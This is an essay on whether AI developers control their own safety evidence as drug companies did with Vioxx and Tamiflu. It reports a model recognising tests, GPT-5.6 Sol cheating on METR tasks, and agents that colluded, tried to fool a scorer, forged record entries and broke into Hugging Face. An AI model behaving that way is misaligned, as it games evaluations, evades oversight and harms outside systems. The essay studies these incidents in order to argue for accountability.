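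The conclusion about misalignment depends on the August risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of this argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote the outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

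A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but it can't establish whether the experiments behind it happened as described. METR had received more material for an earlier review. In March, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developer, and other material. METR reviewed the February version of the report and a revised version it received on 3 March.

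Even with full access, outsiders would have trouble interpreting some results. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 often seems to recognise when it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in one evaluation, the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than two earlier Claude models. The model may have improved, or it may have recognised the test and behaved well only there. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations can't identify every failure before release.

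The card also includes unfavorable results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic would have left this result out if it had wanted the card only to promote the model.

Developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on how much they publish about their models. In December 2025, it reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added new companies and questions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the companies scored in 2024 had become more secretive. The scores cover training data and the use of models as well as safety tests, and they don't measure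 whether the disclosures are true.

### One model, three scores

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

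METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the final tests would check.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
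|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (three of ten), 50% if the analyst drops those attempts (three of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success (seven of ten). The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the same ten attempts would put it below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending on the rule.

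The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants usable work, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task without one. Scoring cheating as success gives the model credit for defeating the test, which is a different skill from programming and a worrying one. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

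METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. In July 2001, Merck counted the deaths in one of its Alzheimer's trials in two ways but sent the FDA only one count. A developer that reported only the 11.3-hour figure would have given readers a correct number without giving them any reason to doubt it.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, so its judgement was not wholly independent. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said both sides understood that this review was for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions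 based on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR took some comfort from the fact that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too, but added that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. METR's reassurance is weaker than its warning, because a developer that catches clumsy cheating may still miss careful deception.

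### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by running programs, were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and capture a "flag", a string of characters that proved it had succeeded. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into that way, which means many of the agents had an impossible task.

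OpenAI initially said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In late July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A month later, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a fuller account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that the models' main aim was not to get the answers.

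OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting a flag by a forbidden method. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

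The early explanation was right that the agents were trying to pass the test, but it was incomplete. An agent that learns to deceive the scorer could do more damage than one that steals an answer, because it could spoil every later result that depends on the scorer instead of just one. Some agents also developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied contain such false entries, all apparently small trials of the method. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

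OpenAI's description of the main model also changed. In July, the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI called the second model an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and told the investigators that it had never been intended for production. "Pre-release" may only have meant unreleased, but a reader in July would have expected the model to go on sale.

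### What the investigators were allowed to see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.

| Matter | What OpenAI disclosed | What the investigators could check |
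|---|---|---|
| Which models attacked | A research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% of the agents were the research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol, but the investigators could not run the research model |
| Why they attacked | To solve the evaluation | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Earlier incidents | Agents had used the software store to communicate since May and caused an outage in early July | The incidents in training were out of scope |
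| OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes | Described in its technical report | Out of scope |

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, and they substantially revised their report after each return visit. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. If the investigation had ended on the second day, the report would have been noticeably different and based on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

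They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, though most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a small part of what the agent had done. They could not have done this check with only a summary, even an honest one.

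The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI could remove any private information from the investigators' report, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators were satisfied that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from redactions they had marked.

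OpenAI itself disclosed the least flattering information. Its technical report revealed that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That counts in OpenAI's favour, but the victim had made the attack public first, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed an incident that nobody else had noticed. The outside investigators did not confirm OpenAI's account of its own failures, because they did not see the technical report before publication and had agreed not to examine the company's response.

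METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

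### Who can demand evidence?

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can demand documents from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it suspects a serious risk. The experts can ask for access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

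These powers would cover much of what METR and Redwood had to negotiate for, but the Commission has to decide to use them. European drug regulators also had a legal right to Roche's full trial reports on Tamiflu and did not ask for them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a safety policy and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary must say how far they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This requirement could cover a research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

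California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar attack might count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, which lawyers could dispute.

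New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York will rely mainly on companies' own reports.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could do useful work under the accord, but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement without breaking the law.

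Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators already in place before an incident could see internal tests and monitoring records as they appear, instead of asking for them afterwards. Their independence will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and whether the company can remove them. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October but worked under the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new ones.

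## Where does the comparison between drug companies and AI developers hold, and where does it fail?

The Vioxx and Tamiflu disputes were about what a company can do with its own evidence before anyone else sees it. Most published comparisons between medicine and AI address a different question, whether AI needs a regulator like the FDA with the power to keep a product off the market. The comparison holds for control of evidence, because AI developers also see their own test results first. There is evidence that some have taken advantage of this, though mostly to make their products look more capable rather than safer. The comparison is weaker on what the tests measure, because AI tests have no outcomes as definite as the deaths and heart attacks that a drug trial can count.

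### An FDA for AI?

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable AI models and requiring independent audits.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. It works for drugs because the regulator can identify the molecule and the company, can tell when a trial is under way, and knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't call these obstacles permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block most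 drugs, and took decades to develop.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, is more favourable to the comparison. It recommends requiring approval before release. The developer would have to demonstrate safety, and outside auditors would check the evidence. Its main model is the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices, including software. Such devices are a better comparison for AI than pills are, because software changes after it goes on sale, but they are less useful for understanding the sponsors of drug trials.

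The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports more doubt among its experts, many of whom answered "No, at least not in that exact form". They thought FDA methods suited a specific application better than a general model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. They most valued that the FDA makes companies produce evidence and then analyses it independently, sometimes reaching a different conclusion. Vioxx and Tamiflu support this part of the argument well.

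*Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation. A commentary, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, objects that a licence for software that generates speech could be unconstitutional, and questions what "proven safe" would mean. The second objection is a good argument against licensing but not against disclosure, because a developer can hand over its test records even if nobody has agreed on a pass mark.

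All these works compare regulators, whereas McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) compare the companies themselves in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and they list Merck with Volkswagen and the tobacco industry as a warning. They write that Merck "purposely obscured concerning data" about Vioxx for five years. This is too strong, because Merck announced the results of the VIGOR trial in March 2000 and sent them to the FDA that June. The evidence better supports the charge that Merck held back particular analyses and presented others misleadingly. That charge is also more relevant to AI, since a developer could do both in a 200-page system card.

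*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" and mentions drug companies only in passing. The drug cases only partly support this claim, since the FDA found unfavorable results in Merck's own data.

### Five ways to shape a result

| Choice | In the drug cases | In AI | Has it happened in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Merck credited naproxen with the difference in heart attacks | The baseline in a study of how much a model helps novices | Some reports omit the human baseline or describe it poorly, but there is no clear sign that a developer chose one to hide a risk |
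| Counting rule | Merck used different windows for deaths in two trials | How to score cheating, who grades the answers, whether safeguards are on | Yes, some reports give results only with safeguards on |
| Cut-off date | The VIGOR article omitted three late heart attacks | Testing an early version, or stopping before testers get the best from a model | It could, but there seems to be no clear public case |
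| Unreported results | Eight of the ten Kaiser trials never appeared in journals | Test runs that stay in the company's logs | Yes for capability scores, but only a possibility for safety tests |
| Delay | Merck took two years to send the FDA a full count of deaths | A system card that appears after the model | Yes |

The effect of the choice of comparator is easiest to see in an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Suppose 20% of novices can plan a difficult laboratory procedure using only a search engine, and a new model raises this to 25%, a ratio of 1.25. By the next release, that model is an ordinary tool, so the developer lets the control group use it, and the newer model again raises the success rate by a factor of 1.25. If this pattern continues, 49% of novices succeed with the fourth model, almost two and a half times the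 original rate, although the ratio in each study is only 1.25.

A developer should compare a new model with both the previous model, to show what one release adds, and a search engine, to show what AI has added altogether. With only one comparison group, the developer could explain away an alarming result by claiming that the group had performed unusually poorly, much as Merck explained away the heart attacks in VIGOR.

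McCaslin and colleagues cite model reports in which developers claim their model beats the average human without defining the humans' expertise, and others with no human comparison. They also cite companies that compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. This is the familiar commercial use of a weak comparator, to make a product look better. In a safety test, developers would instead be tempted to choose a strong control group, which would make the new model look harmless.

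Counting rules can change an AI result even more than they changed the Vioxx results, as METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The choice of judge matters too, because developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features easily swayed these AI judges' safety assessments. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that a medical AI's apparent safety depended on whether the judge was human or AI, and on whether an AI judge came from the same provider as the model.

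Some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards switched on, according to work that McCaslin and colleagues cite. This is the clearest problem in published reports, and it resembles on-treatment counting. The results may be accurate while the safeguards hold, but they leave out what happens once somebody bypasses them.

Unreported runs are harder to detect. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 50 dangerous questions correctly on any attempt, and the developer runs the test ten times, the lowest score will typically be about 49% and the highest about 71%. A safety team could report the lowest score and a marketing team the highest, and both would be real results. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They treat the same behaviour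 in safety testing as a future possibility.

Outsiders are less likely to notice an unreported AI test than an unpublished drug trial, because the test may leave no record outside the developer's computers. Hundreds of doctors know that a large trial took place, and Keiji Hayashi could trace the unpublished Tamiflu trials through conferences.

Delays in publishing AI safety reports are well documented. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, the company's name for a system card. Google had promised in 2023 to publish a report for every major release more powerful than existing models. Even a delay of weeks, much shorter than Merck's two years, matters for AI products because they have short lives. If a model is a company's best for six months, four weeks is about 15% of that time, equivalent to nearly ten months of Vioxx's time on sale.

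### How AI differs from a drug

The FDA and a drug company agree on endpoints, the outcomes that will decide whether a trial has succeeded. An endpoint may be death, or a surrogate such as a shrinking tumour, which doctors can measure sooner. AI tests are nearly all surrogates. A high score on a biology test may mean that a model could help someone make a weapon, but researchers can't check this by waiting to see whether people make one. Researchers who examined more than 440 AI tests also found unclear definitions and weak methods, according to Tom's Guide's *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*.

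Both sides in the Vioxx dispute agreed on what counted as a death. Without agreed endpoints like this, an AI developer has more freedom to choose a convenient measure, and an outsider who disagrees with the developer may have no better measure to offer.

Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, with regulators' stress tests of financial institutions. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Fixing the test plan in advance would not have helped, because the people who wrote it had not imagined so large a fall.

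The comparison also fails because even a complete and honest report on an AI model could mislead. A pill stays the same after its trial, but customers can adjust a model, connect it to new tools or place it in a program that makes it more capable. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that drug companies must repeat tests when the product or its use changes, while people often apply AI safety results too broadly. Some models also appear to recognise tests and may behave better in them, which a pill cannot do.

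Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with their regulator, since they will need approval for the next drug. Most AI developers need no licence, so governments have limited influence over them, much as the FDA had over Merck after Vioxx went on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study showing how quickly the FDA's influence fades after approval. Five years after the FDA approved the drugs in the study in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies.

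AI developers have been more candid than Merck and Roche in some respects. Anthropic has published poor results for its own models, and OpenAI admitted missing warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) credits both companies with disclosing incidents but argues that voluntary transparency is not a safety system. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* adds that AI leaders who stress the dangers of their technology may have selfish reasons. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds impressive, whereas Merck had nothing to gain from publicising Vioxx's link to heart attacks. But admitting to missed warning signs does not make a company look impressive, so such admissions deserve some weight.

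### Testing a model without permission

The biggest difference in AI's favour is that outsiders can test a released model themselves. Afrasyab, working alone, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google through ordinary free or paid accounts. Repeating VIGOR, by contrast, would take 8,000 patients. The Cochrane reviewers had no comparable way to test Tamiflu, so they had to spend more than three years asking Roche for its reports.

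Results from ordinary access to a model are hard to repeat if the developer alters or retires it. The developer also normally keeps the model's safeguards on during such access. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

Most of these limits disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then keep an unchanging copy. Researchers can turn off the safeguards, run a test a thousand times and publish the results without the developer's permission. The developer gains little by hiding a bad result, because other people can run the test and find a similar one.

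But the weights don't include the developer's own test records, so outsiders can use them to show that a model is dangerous but not whether the developer knew. Merck's internal memoranda helped to answer that question for Vioxx. Studies with human volunteers also remain expensive. And while Merck could take Vioxx off the market within days, a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Open weights therefore make it much easier to check a model after release, but also more important to check it beforehand.

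### A clinical study report for AI

Outsiders can't check most tests of closed models in this way, so they need something like the reports that Cochrane sought from Roche. A system card is more like a journal article, because the developer chooses which results to include and how much to explain. The table lists what a fuller document would contain.

| Part | Clinical study report | AI counterpart |
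|---|---|---|
| Plan | Protocol and amendments | A dated plan with the question, tasks, stopping rule, grounds for excluding results, and the result that would change the conclusion |
| Product | Drug, dose and placebo | Exact model version, settings, safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Records | Data on each patient | Every run, including pilots, crashes and abandoned attempts |
| Counting | Definitions of each outcome | Scoring rules, graders' instructions and how often graders agreed |
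| Exclusions | Patients missing from the analysis, with reasons | Runs missing from the analysis, with reasons and totals both ways |
| Incidents | Accounts of deaths and serious adverse events | Full records of cheating, escapes and attempts to deceive a grader |

Several proposals address parts of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the people who built a test first published a plan with their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers fix the model version and exact prompts beforehand, disclose their pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to give the number of runs, the safeguards in use, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Their standard would greatly improve system cards, but it doesn't require developers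 to hand over the runs themselves.

For example, a developer might test a model on 200 tasks, five times each, after saying it will add safeguards if the model succeeds in 20% of attempts. Software crashes end 40 of the 1,000 runs, so the developer leaves them out and reports 180 successes in 960, or 19%. If the model had already solved the task in all 40 crashed runs, the true figure would be 220 in 1,000, or 22%, which is above the threshold. Checking this would require the records of those 40 runs, which a reader of the system card doesn't have.

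A developer should not use its analysis plan to justify leaving out results, as happened with the cut-off date in VIGOR. If it learns of a dangerous result after its own cut-off, it should keep the planned analysis and report the late result beside it. It should also be free to run extra tests, as long as it labels them as unplanned, because new models do unexpected things.

### Cost, secrecy and the choice of evaluator

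Unlike a drug trial's table of heart attacks, some of these records would be dangerous to publish, such as a transcript in which a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A regulator could go further and read the full records in confidence, perhaps on the developer's premises so that there is no second copy to steal.

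Developers could also overuse danger as a reason to withhold data, as Roche did with privacy. The danger of publishing a transcript rarely justifies hiding how many runs there were, how many the developer excluded, or which safeguards were on.

Cost is a weaker objection in AI than in medicine. A large clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that expensive compliance favours big companies. But most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the trials, and AI developers already run their tests on computers that can save every step. Depositing a plan needn't cause much delay either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which cites FDA review of clinical trials as a precedent for registering AI research plans, suggests that automation could make the process much faster. Its aim is to prevent forbidden research, but the same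 register could also be used to catch selective reporting. Small developers whose models are far from the frontier could be exempt.

Reading the records is the harder part. A regulator could check a random sample, which would catch a common problem but probably miss a rare one, and the rare one might be worse. If 1% of the runs contain something the developer failed to report, a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only one run in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 18%. The regulator would therefore also need automated searches and enough skilled staff to check the results.

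A right to see AI developers' records would achieve little unless the regulator had the money and staff to examine them. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests funding an AI regulator at least as well as those in other safety-critical fields, and gives the example of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

Outside evaluators could share the work, but the developer usually chooses them. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that regulators collect compulsory fees from the industry and hire the evaluators themselves. This would be better than letting each company pick its own evaluator, but it wouldn't remove the industry's influence. By one 2022 estimate, company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work, and the AI Now Institute complains that the agency has to negotiate with the companies over how to use the money. AI Now also foresees a problem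 specific to AI, because evaluators may have to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell their own AI products.

Few AI experts are independent of the industry. A 2020 study cited by AI Frontiers found that 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Afrasyab had no such ties to the four developers, but his own company funded his study and he was one of its three human raters. Banning every conflict of interest would leave too few people to do the work. A more practical rule would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, dismissing them or vetoing their findings, and would let the regulator decide which details are too dangerous to publish. Refusing payment, as METR did for its reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator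 still needs the developer's permission to do another review.
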